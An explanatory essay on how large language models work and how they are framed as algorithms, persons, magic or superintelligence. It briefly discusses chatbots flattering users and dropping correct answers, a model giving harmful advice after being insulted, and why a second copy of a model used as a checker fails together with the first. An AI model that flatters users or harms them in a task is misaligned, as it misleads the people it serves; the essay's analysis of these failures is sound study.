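# Clever Algorithm or Superhuman Mind? How Large Language Models Are Described and Why It Matters

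## What language models are, and the four ways people describe them

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to act as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People describe these systems as algorithms, as something like persons, as magic, or as superintelligent. Each of these framings emphasizes some of the system's features and suggests how to act towards it. People disagree about which framing serves users best. Much of the disagreement is about how far a model's workings explain its behavior, so this section covers the workings first.

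### How developers make a model

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces every token with a whole number. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the " (with a space at the end), which becomes 3086, 9059, 10139, 402, 290, 220. The word "the" is 3086 the first time and 290 the second, because a space in front of a word counts as part of the token.

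The network converts each of these numbers into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. A layer multiplies the lists by large tables of adjustable values, called parameters, and then applies a simple operation such as replacing negative values with zero. A step called attention mixes information between positions in the text, so that "bank" ends up with a different list beside "river" than beside "loan". After the last layer, the network outputs one score for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

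Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. A training program takes a stretch of real text, has the network predict each token from the ones before it, and computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of about 0.22, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The program then calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the penalty, adjusts each one slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with more text. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts by hand; the parameters come to encode whatever regularities help lower the penalty, in a form that nobody chose.

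This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", because quiz questions often appear in lists.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists what developers usually use: finished answers to instructions, which the model learns to imitate; preference data, in which a judge has chosen between two answers; and automatic verification, where a program checks a result, such as whether code passes its tests, and the training rewards success. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company pretrained the models on public internet text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then post-trained them towards the values in a document it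 calls Claude's constitution.

Post-training can change a model's behavior in situations very unlike the training examples. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that it trained a model on a small set of chat transcripts in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. This training reduced the rate of misbehavior to zero in a test where the model faced a dilemma itself and acted through software tools. So "next-token prediction" correctly describes how a finished assistant produces text, one token at a time, but it does not fully describe what developers trained the assistant to do. In the later stages, they rewarded good answers and not only resemblance to web pages.

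There is also an element of chance in every answer. The network supplies probabilities, and separate software draws a token from them, usually at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens were possible, with scores 5, 3 and 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 percent. At T = 2 they are about 67, 24 and 9 percent, so the unlikely tokens turn up much more often. The same question can therefore get different answers, so a single impressive or embarrassing reply is one of many the model could have given.

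### One prompt, from question to answer

In an example that Willison works through, a user types "what's the weather in San Francisco?" Before the model receives the question, the surrounding software, which programmers call a harness, puts a system prompt in front of it. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the user does not see, here including how to request a weather function. The harness also adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The result is a single document, a dialogue that breaks off where the assistant's reply should start, so the model answers the question by completing the document.

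The software turns the document into tokens, the network computes probabilities, the sampler draws one token, and the software appends it to the document and runs the network again. After several rounds, the new tokens form a request, get_weather("San Francisco"), between the agreed markers. The model has no connection to a weather service; it has only produced text. The harness finds the request by simple pattern matching, runs the function as any other program would, adds the result, 61 degrees and partly cloudy, to the end of the document, and runs the model again. Because the forecast is now in the text, a sentence reporting it is by far the most likely continuation, and the user sees that sentence.

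If the user asks a follow-up question, the harness sends the entire conversation again, because the model keeps nothing between runs. Many current models also generate "reasoning" before the reply, which is text that goes through the problem and possible solutions. Willison compares it to a person thinking out loud. Mechanically, the extra tokens allow more computation before the model generates the answer.

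An agent is the same arrangement with more tools and more rounds. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison uses the definition "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Replacing the weather function with functions that edit files and run code turns the loop into a coding agent. Willison estimates that a basic version takes a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes far more. Most of such an agent's capability comes from the model's parameters, which no one wrote by hand.

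### The four framings

Calling a model an **algorithm** describes what it consists of. Halvar Flake, who writes about reverse engineering, does this in ADD / XOR / ROL's *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), which describes a language model as "just MatMul with interspersed nonlinearities". MatMul is matrix multiplication, the operation that uses the model's large tables of parameters. This is an accurate description of the machinery, but the word "just" adds something further, and objections to it need a separate argument.

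The **person-like** framing describes a model in the words people use for each other, such as saying that it knows, wants or plans, or that it is honest or evasive. Taken literally, this is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human. But one can also use these words to predict behavior without taking them literally. Anthropic does something similar in *Claude's Constitution*, where Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain that they write of "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts, given how much human text it was trained on, and because they think some human-like qualities may be worth encouraging. Researchers write this way too. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) reports an analysis of hundreds of thousands of research articles, which found that human terms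 for language models were common and becoming more so.

The **magical** framing, in its stricter sense, is the claim that people don't understand how language models work. The blog post *LLMs are weird, man* distinguishes this sense, "I have no idea how it even works", from the use of "magic" as praise for something that does amazing things. For example, an engineer can state exactly how an ordinary computer stores the number two, but the post's author could not state how Claude represents the concept, any more than how a brain does. Engineers know how the model encodes words and how training proceeds, but they cannot say how predicting tokens adds up to the tasks it performs. This is usually called opacity, which means that people can inspect a system's parts but cannot explain or predict its behavior from them. Opacity alone does not establish the stronger claim that nobody could understand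 the system.

The **superintelligent** framing concerns performance. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Current models exceed them in some of it, which is a much lower bar. Quanta Magazine has covered OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two open problems in black hole physics that the new model solved before its release. Yet in a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported record benchmark scores for the preceding version but rated it "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" at automating AI research. Observers call this unevenness jagged capability.

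The four framings answer four questions: what the system consists of, how best to predict its behavior, whether anyone understands it, and how well it performs. The answer to one rarely determines the answer to another. A chess program is entirely an algorithm, and its programmers can explain how it searches for moves. It beats every human player at chess but can do nothing else. A dog is easy to predict from what it wants, though few owners know any neuroscience. Anthropic's constitution combines several of the framings. It uses the language of character for a system that the company made by numerical optimization, and Askell and colleagues write that the beings they are helping to make may one day match or surpass people in ability.

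Some apparent disagreements about fact are partly about which question to answer. In 2025 the economist Scott Cunningham wrote about research on how Claude composes rhyming verse. Before the model begins a second line to rhyme with "grab it", features that represent "rabbit" and "habit" are already active, and the line then leads up to one of them. Cunningham called this planning. Another economist, DeLong (2025), replied in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* that the models are still too simple for words like "planning" to be useful, and preferred to call them kernel-smoother functions. A kernel smoother is a statistical method that estimates an unknown value by averaging known values near it, with more weight on the nearest. Both descriptions are consistent with the rhyme words being active early. The two economists differ on which vocabulary helps readers form correct expectations about what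 comes next.

### One event, described four ways

In the autumn of 2026, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez described asking ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check a paper that he and a former student had published in 2023 (*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, 2026). According to the reply, the proof of Theorem 17 wrongly described the kernels of certain transformations, but the theorem still seemed to hold once this was corrected. The reply was right, and the former student had noticed the same mistake some months earlier.

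In algorithmic terms, software converted the paper to tokens, the network computed probabilities for one token after another, and the sampler drew text containing a true statement about Theorem 17. In person-like terms, ChatGPT read the proof, noticed that the authors had made a mistake, and judged that it did little damage. Castillo-Ramirez slips into this language too, taking some comfort that "the AI also believes the final calculation is correct". In the magical description, a mathematician uploaded a paper, asked a question, and got the error back, and no one can trace which parameters were responsible or say whether another wording would have worked as well. Someone describing the model as a superintelligence would say that it caught an error the authors and the journal had missed.

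That last description fits the facts least well, because a human co-author reached the objection first. The other three are compatible with each other and with everything that happened, but they suggest different next steps. A user who thinks of the model as a sampler might run the check again to see whether the same objection comes back, one who thinks of it as a colleague might ask for its reasoning, and one who thinks of it as magic might save the prompt. Castillo-Ramirez checked the objection by hand, which requires none of these descriptions. The AI flagged mistakes in five of a few dozen papers, and the mistakes in all five were real. Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many it missed in the others.

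Other trials show that performance varies widely even within this one kind of task. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of published AI papers, experts confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes (83 percent) that an AI checker flagged. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tried several models on four economics papers whose errors Toda already knew. On a famous 1985 paper by Jean Tirole, every model at first endorsed the faulty result, at least in essence, and the flaw came out only after Toda steered the conversation towards it. On another paper, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the error from a single prompt and supplied a proof that Toda considers more elegant than the published correction. However, that correction had been public since 2023 and may have been in the training data.

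A much larger exercise went worse. A post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, reports that many of these were the AI's own errors, and that experts spotted them quickly. The first supposed error was a claim that simulations match observations, which the astrophysicist Paul Torrey judged perhaps generous but backed by evidence. Torrey looked at only a few items, so there is no overall error rate to compare with the 83 percent. Some of the difference may be because it is easier to show that a lemma is wrong than that a conclusion about galaxies is overstated.

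### ELIZA and the AI effect

The argument over how to describe conversational programs is about sixty years old. In the early 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program called ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the history *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he intended it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, not as a chatbot. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist.

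*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a method simple enough to work through by hand. The program scanned the typed sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the highest-ranked one. One rule looked for any sentence with "you" and, somewhere after it, "me". It put the words between them into a ready-made reply, so "It seems that you hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you". If the program found no keyword, it gave an empty remark or went back to something earlier. Weizenbaum had the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. When a therapist responds to a story about a boat ride with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a purpose behind it. Weizenbaum pointed out that the speaker supplies the understanding.

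Weizenbaum published ELIZA's rules partly to dispel the illusion that it was intelligent. Once a program is explained in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away"; the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. But Kelli María Korducki writes in History.com that users went on attributing understanding and empathy to ELIZA even after they learned how rudimentary it was, and that their attachment appalled Weizenbaum. These are recollections about early users, not measurements, but they give a first reason to doubt that explaining a program is enough to change how people respond to it.

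Weizenbaum's two shelves are an early version of what later writers call the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling something intelligent once people understand how it works. The standard example is chess, which was considered a mark of intelligence until programs played it well, and then many people reclassified it as routine computation. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this as a recurring pattern in the field. The pattern is a reason to be suspicious when someone argues that a system is not intelligent because we know how it works, but it does not show that every such reclassification is a mistake. ELIZA's was fair, because its rules account for every reply the program ever gave. No comparable account exists for a language model. An explanation of tokens, training and sampling is true and complete as far as it goes, but a reader who has mastered it still could not work out how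 ChatGPT would respond to Theorem 17.

People who want to demystify language models have three worries about the grander descriptions. They fear that users who see magic will keep repeating phrases that once seemed to work without finding out why. Willison has written an essay on a related comparison, between prompting and spell-casting. They also think that talk of superhuman minds makes workers more afraid for their jobs than they need to be. Finally, they expect people to trust a model that seems like a person or an oracle on questions where it is likely to be wrong. Their opponents answer that a user who knows the algorithm can still predict very little about what a model will do with a particular request, so only the intuition of people with long experience of these systems can guide their use.

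## The argument that a model is only an algorithm

The security researcher Thomas Dullien, who writes as Halvar Flake, published his essay on language models on his blog, ADD / XOR / ROL, in July 2025. In discussions of AI safety, he had been saying that a model is only matrix multiplication with some simple operations in between, and someone had replied that a brain is only proteins and currents. Flake granted that his remark was simplistic and wrote the essay to explain the reasoning behind it. He expects models to solve more and more problems that used to be intractable, and he thinks they may matter as much as electrification did. But he thinks words such as "values", "ethics" and "consciousness" have no place in talk about a mathematical function.

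### Flake's description of a model

Flake starts from the lists of numbers that stand for tokens. Every list has the same length, n, so one can treat each token as a point in a space of n dimensions, and a text as a path from point to point. He compares the path to the video game Snake. It grows at the head, and once it reaches the greatest length the model can process, c, the tail drops off. The model takes the path so far, computes a probability for each possible next point, and the software picks one at random. If the programmer fixes the random numbers in advance, nothing remains to chance, and the whole system is a function from paths to paths:

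(ℝⁿ)ᶜ → (ℝⁿ)ᶜ

Developers train this function to imitate human writing, which includes many things they do not want a model to write. Nobody can define the unwanted sequences mathematically, so developers use examples and counterexamples to nudge the function away from them. On this view, making a model safe means putting an upper limit on the probability that it generates an unwanted sequence.

Flake then argues that human concepts do not apply to such a function. He describes the system as a large recurrence equation that stops producing words when nobody runs it. Asking whether it will "wake up" seems to him as strange as asking a meteorologist whether a numerical weather forecast will. He is baffled by warnings that an AI agent could become an "insider threat". He writes that anyone who connects a random sequence generator to a computer's command line should expect anything to happen,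 but that people who give this warning are attributing intent to a random process. He compares this to the way people once blamed earthquakes on angry gods, and he thinks it makes the technology seem mysterious and frightening.

Flake ends his argument by contrasting models with people. Human thought came out of hundreds of millions of years of selection, and it involves hormones, constant monitoring of energy and an enormous flow of sensation. One can calculate how likely a model is to produce a given sentence, but Flake says he could not begin to do this for a person.

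### The probability of a sequence

The calculation for a model is short. The probability of a reply is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

Every factor also depends on the prompt. If a reply has three tokens and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the reply has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Out of a hundred runs with the same prompt, about nine would produce exactly those three tokens.

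Calculating a limit on how often a model produces unwanted output requires adding up the probabilities of every unwanted sequence, and there are too many sequences to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of length 20, which is about one sentence. A computer that evaluated a billion billion of them per second would need 10⁸² seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Checking only the most likely sequences is not enough, because the probability that a model will make a certain statement is spread over many possible wordings. Even if every token in a 20-token reply has a probability of 0.8, that exact reply has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent.

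Testers can estimate the total by sampling instead. If the true rate of bad replies is p, the chance of finding none in a sample of N is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N. So if 3,000 sampled replies are all clean, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one reply in 1,000 is bad. A service that sends a billion replies could still send about a million bad ones. The estimate also holds only for prompts like the ones in the test. Flake himself points out that for any unwanted sequence short enough to fit, someone can look for the context that makes it most likely, and often an instruction to repeat the sequence would be enough to produce it.

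Flake says that nobody can currently compute the limit he asks for, but his description still helps by making safety a matter of degree. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a model can produce any text unless the sampler throws out unlikely tokens. The useful question is how often it will produce unwanted text. The description also separates two problems that the word "misaligned" tends to combine. Nobody can list the unwanted sequences, and nobody could add up their probabilities even with a list.

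Viewing a model as only an algorithm gives much less help in deciding what to test. No one can go through 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, so a tester has to choose, and will choose by meaning, looking for replies that deceive the user, for example, or help someone make a poison. Flake could perhaps accept a human word like "deceive" here, as a description of how readers would take the text and not of the function. Such words are harder for him to avoid when predicting the effects of training. In Anthropic's experiment with ethical dilemmas, training on examples of good advice in chat removed misbehavior from a test in which the model itself acted through software tools. The two kinds of text have few sequences in common, and the picture of paths and nudges gives no reason to expect this result, though someone who thought in terms of values might have guessed it.

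### Brains and weather as functions

The person who answered Flake with proteins and currents had a point that the essay does not fully answer. If a brain obeys the laws of physics, then a long enough list of numbers could describe its state, and some enormously complicated function would map that list to the brain's state a moment later. So if being a function rules out values or fear in a model, it rules them out in people too.

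Flake replies by pointing to human complexity and to the lack of such probabilities for people. Both differences are real, but the missing probabilities reflect what observers can calculate. If neuroscientists could one day compute how likely a particular woman was to say a particular sentence, it would be odd to conclude that she no longer had values. Flake would also need to explain which part of human complexity and evolutionary history a thing must have before the word "value" applies to it. He offers that passage as his worldview, not as a proof.

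His comparison with weather forecasting is more persuasive, because nobody thinks a simulated storm gets anything wet. Whether it settles the matter depends on the property, since a simulated calculator really does add and a simulated chess player really does play chess. If having a goal is like adding, a program that does the right computation has a goal, but if fear is like wetness, a program could reproduce every outward effect of fear without having it. Flake's list puts "consciousness" next to "values", but the two may need different answers, so a single verdict on all mental words is probably a mistake.

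Meteorological practice also counts against the strict form of Flake's advice. A numerical forecast consists only of pressures, temperatures and wind speeds at points on a grid. Forecasters still talk about fronts and cyclones, because nobody could use the grid without such words. They stopped attributing storms to the wrath of the gods but kept the concept of a cyclone, since tracking cyclones helps them predict where rain will fall. So a system that can be described mathematically can also be described in other terms, as long as those terms support predictions. In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Goedecke accepts that models predict language sequences but rejects Flake's conclusion about human terms.

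Mathematical vocabulary can contain metaphors too. The technical terms for the attention step, which mixes information between positions in a text, include "query", "key" and "head". *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026), an explainer for linguists, statisticians and mathematicians, replaces them with names for what each component does, because its author found the usual terms confusing and could find no basis for them in the fields they seem to come from.

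### "Just predicts the next word"

The claim that a model only predicts the next word is a shorter version of the algorithmic argument, and it reaches many more people than Flake's does. The journalist Kelsey Piper argues against it in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). In her main example, a June 2025 article in The Atlantic, Tyler Austin Harper wrote that models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses" about which word follows another. Piper calls this "highbrow misinformation", a term Joseph Heath coined for statements about climate change that are rarely false as worded but leave well-informed readers with the wrong idea.

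Piper installed the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. This version only continues text. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued with an invented clause about the first president ever to resign under fire. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the request as part of a story and continued with a Mrs. Taylor who buried an old question among some documents. Given the same request, Claude wrote a poem that correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes, though some lines did not scan.

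The models in this comparison differ in size and age as well as in training. GPT-2 is small and old, as Piper acknowledges, and a large recent base model would get the history question right far more often, especially if the prompt looked like a list of questions with answers. So the test does not support her claim that almost all intelligent behavior comes from the training after the base model. A reader objected below the article that every model is a next-token predictor at every stage, that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that nearly all the information is already in the base model.

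Part of this quarrel comes from the word "predict", which changes its meaning during training. Suppose that in the training text a certain sum is followed by the right answer 70 percent of the time and by a common mistake 30 percent of the time. If the model gives the right answer a probability of p and the mistake the rest, its average penalty is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. A perfect predictor of this text therefore makes the mistake in 30 percent of its runs. Now suppose that a later stage of training gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the mistake. The average reward is simply p, which is highest at p = 1. After that stage, the model's probabilities no longer forecast what any body of text contains. The reader is right that the software still draws one token at a time from a list of probabilities, and may be right about where most of the information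 comes from. But someone who hears "predicts the next word" will expect the 30 percent, and that expectation is wrong for a system that developers have trained on rewards.

Piper also argues from results. Within five minutes of a casual request, Claude found, downloaded and ran GPT-2 for her, while in another window it was changing the code of a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot of the error message, worked out the cause and fixed it. One person's success is weak evidence of how reliable a model is, and the same reader reported roughly breaking even on a programming task with Claude. The example is a stronger answer to Harper, who held that models are not smart "in any meaningful or recognizably human sense", because a single clear case of finding and fixing an unfamiliar fault counts against such a general claim.

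### How a model predicts a line break

Scott Alexander thinks that Piper described the later training well, but he answers her readers' objection differently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published in February 2026, he argues that even a pure next-token predictor would not be "just" that, because the phrase confuses the process that shaped a system with how the system works. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a math problem is not thinking about reproduction, even indirectly. Alexander draws a closer parallel from predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensations and adjusting itself when it is wrong. If that is right, prediction also shaped the part of the brain that does arithmetic, even though people do arithmetic by steps such as carrying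 the one.

Alexander's main point does not depend on the parallel with the brain, which relies on a theory he calls a close but not exact match. Training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty, which in principle could be a huge table of word frequencies or a procedure for working out the answer. Finding out which requires looking inside the model. Alexander's example is a study in which Anthropic researchers looked inside a model doing a task that is literally next-token prediction.

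*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, predicts where lines end in fixed-width text. The model receives only token numbers, including those for line breaks, so it can't see the margin as a person can. The researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model gave line breaks high probability in the right places at every width.

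In one prompt used by Gurnee and colleagues, the lines run to about 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the period after it, but only eight are left, so the correct next token is a line break. Gurnee and colleagues found that the network has some equivalent of each of the four quantities it needs to get this right: the current character count, the width of the earlier lines, the difference between the two, and the length of the word it has not yet produced.

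The count begins as a rough estimate. Several attention components in the first layer detect how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiply by an average of about four characters per token, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Components in the next layer refine the estimate. The network stores the count as a position on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, rather than as a single growing number. A straight line would require either enormous values for high counts or spacing so small that the network could not tell 41 from 42. Giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would work but would use far too many dimensions. The curve is a compromise that keeps neighboring counts distinguishable while using few dimensions.

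The network represents the width of the earlier lines on a similar curve. Other attention components compare the two by rotating one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is then strongest when the line is nearly full. One such component could not distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17, so the network combines several with different offsets. Near the end of the computation, the network represents the space remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

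To test whether the network uses the pattern that tracks the count, the researchers altered it. When they deleted the six dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. When they replaced the internal count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt with the typical pattern for another count, the prediction changed accordingly. They also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, and they compare these sequences to visual illusions.

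This is good evidence about a narrow skill. The researchers leave open how the network combines the widths of several earlier lines. They also say that their geometric method takes a lot of researchers' time and suits quantities that people already know how to define, such as a count. Others have since studied the same task. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports tests of openly available models and concludes that size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) uses the helix as a target in training.

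The study supports the claim that a model is an algorithm, though not in the sense people usually mean. Gurnee and colleagues found an algorithm that estimates the count, compares it with the width and checks whether the word fits. No programmer wrote it, and the description of tokens, layers and sampling does not include it. People who call a model "just an algorithm" usually mean the procedure for running the network, which engineers know completely and which is much the same for a good model and a useless one. Whether one answer is better than another depends on the procedures that training has built into the parameters, and researchers have worked out only a few of these.

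The same distinction weakens the economist DeLong's remark that a model's output is "interpolation" and not reasoning. A kernel smoother's output depends on which known cases count as near the new one. Two passages of prose can share no words and still have the same number of characters left on the line. If the network has arranged its internal space so that these passages lie close together for that reason, it has already counted the characters, and calling the last step interpolation leaves out that computation.

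### The stochastic parrots dispute

The best-known phrase in this argument, "stochastic parrot", is older than ChatGPT. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which discusses models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper covers other topics, including bias in training data and the need to document it.

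Their reasoning about meaning comes from an earlier paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. The training data contain only the forms, so a model that learns from them has no access to the meanings. Bender, Gebru and colleagues add that models had done well on comprehension tests by exploiting accidental cues, and that careful changes to the test data could reveal this. They say the output seems meaningful because readers automatically form a picture of who wrote a text and what that person intended, even when nobody intended anything. Their paper reproduces questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, in which GPT-3 supplied a detailed career for the group's leader that reads as if the writer had looked him up.

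The reply that best fits today's systems starts from the parrot theory's own terms. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges points out that Bender and Koller allowed for an exception. They wrote that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training data paired forms with something outside language. One of their examples was a collection of Java programs with unit tests, which show whether a program does what it should. Developers now train models on large amounts of this kind of signal, such as whether code runs, whether a proof checker accepts a proof, and how people rate an answer. Most leading models also train on images. Gyges concludes that the argument either applies only to systems trained on text alone, which are no longer the most advanced, or goes beyond its own premises.

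This seems right for programming and mathematics. A reward for passing a test depends on what the program does, not on whether it resembles good code. The argument is weaker for the rest of language. Tests of Java code connect a model to the behavior of Java, not to grief or the taste of coffee, and Bender and Koller called even the Java case "partial grounding". Some items on Gyges's list, such as multiple-choice exams, are mostly more text. Gyges also objects that if meaning is defined as a link to something outside language, the conclusion about text-only training follows from the definition, and no experiment could count against it. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it does not show that another definition is correct.

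Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the central passage sentence by sentence and defends most of it. Salvaggio argues that a model that looks up a train's position is still responding to text about the train, so access to live data changes how useful the model is but not its relation to the world. Salvaggio finds it hardest to defend the claim that generated text rests on no model of the reader's state of mind, since an entire industry now uses human ratings to adjust models to suit an imagined reader. Salvaggio's own version of the metaphor describes fluent text produced without informed intention or accountability. Bender, Gebru and colleagues had similarly proposed in a footnote that one way to recognize communicative intent is to ask whether the system, or the organization running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Rewarding a model for passing tests does not make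 it accountable in the way that the risk of losing a license would if it told a patient the wrong dose.

Bender still holds the original position and now also gives advice about language. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends "probabilistic automation" in place of "artificial intelligence", "output" in place of "answer", and "undesirable output" in place of "hallucination". Bender and Inie reject "hallucination" because all of a model's output is synthetic text from the same probabilistic process, so desirable and undesirable outputs differ only for the people who interpret them. Bender made a stronger claim in a lecture covered by The Student Life in *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. She said that when a model's output is correct, it is "just by chance", and that one might as well consult a Magic 8 Ball, the toy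 that gives a random answer to any question.

Correct answers and errors do come from a common process, and this is useful for users to know. Nothing in an ordinary reply marks it as correct, so a user who expects errors to look different will miss them. But the comparison with a Magic 8 Ball is wrong. The toy's answers have no connection to the question, whereas experts confirmed most of the mistakes that the AI checker in *To Err Is Human* flagged. A process can involve chance and still be right most of the time, as good weather forecasting is. Successes and errors also sometimes differ inside the system. In the line-break study, misleading character sequences caused errors by disrupting particular attention components, and researchers could see the disruption.

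### What follows about ability, understanding and risk

Being an algorithm hardly limits what a model can do. Multiplication tables and chess programs are algorithms, and language models that produce one token at a time have solved open problems in mathematics. Knowing some details of the system does help a user, such as that a model keeps nothing between runs, but calling the model an algorithm doesn't convey those details.

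Describing a model as an algorithm does not settle whether it understands anything. If understanding a sentence requires an intention to communicate, the human ratings and code tests used in training do not obviously provide it, and Bender's argument is reasonable. If understanding requires internal states that correspond to the subject and that the system uses to get answers right, then Claude 3.5 Haiku has a little understanding of line widths. Applying that standard to medicine or law would require similar studies in those fields, which would be much harder because nobody can define a diagnosis as precisely as a character count.

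Flake and Bender do not take "only an algorithm" to mean "harmless", though people sometimes do. The 2021 paper Bender co-wrote is titled "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", and Flake's analogy is of dice connected to a command line. Restricting which files an AI agent can reach makes sense whether one regards it as a random generator or as a possibly disloyal employee.

The comparison to dice can also mislead readers about risk, because throws of a die are independent. Suppose that a model makes a dangerous error in 1 percent of tasks, and that a company has a second copy of the model check each result. If the copies failed independently, both would fail in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or one in 10,000. But the two copies have the same parameters, so an input that causes one to fail is likely to cause the other to fail. If the checker therefore misses half of the errors, the rate is one in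 200. Flake's mathematics doesn't require independence, since every probability in it depends on the preceding text. The word "dice" implies independence, much as "insider" implies a motive. To know its real error rate, the company has to measure how often the two copies fail together.

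## Describing models in human terms

Flake objects to calling an AI agent an "insider threat" because the phrase attributes a motive to a mathematical function. But people often make good predictions by attributing motives to many things that are not people. Decades before ChatGPT, the philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to work out when this succeeds.

### Three ways to predict a flattering chatbot

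Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the method fails if the clock doesn't work as designed. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Chess players do this when they expect a computer not to take a knight because it would lose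 a rook by doing so.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak poem, and the chatbot calls it moving and original. The user wonders what the chatbot will say about a business plan.

The physical stance would require following the currents in a data center's chips, which nobody can do. Even the arithmetic the chips carry out, a low-level description of the design, is too long to do by hand. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations per token, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹³ operations. At one operation per second, a person would need almost two million years. A computer can do the arithmetic in seconds, but that amounts to running the chatbot on the business plan, so the user would be observing its response, not predicting it.

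A user taking the design stance would ask how developers trained the chatbot. If they rewarded replies that people rated highly, and people gave higher ratings to replies that praised them, the business plan will get praise too. This reasoning also suggests less flattery in work where a program checked the results during training, such as code that had to pass tests. But companies publish few details of their training. They also didn't intend the flattery, so someone who relied on their stated aims would have predicted an honest review.

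Someone taking the intentional stance needs to assume only that the chatbot wants to please the user. They can then predict that it will praise the user's business plan, give up a correct answer if the user objects, and rate a poem lower if the user says a rival wrote it. This method takes by far the least effort, and a user can check all three predictions in a few minutes.

Describing a model in human terms goes wrong when the description attributes the wrong desire to it. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of how fiction affects AI assistants, the researchers had another model play a user who insults Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, halfway through a conversation about everyday advice. Kimi sometimes responded with harmful advice, even without any special training. This would look like spite in a person, but in the transcripts the researchers read, Kimi was reversing its earlier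 safe advice, apparently because it had treated the insult as a rejection of that advice. If so, a polite objection should have much the same effect, and an insult about something unrelated should have less.

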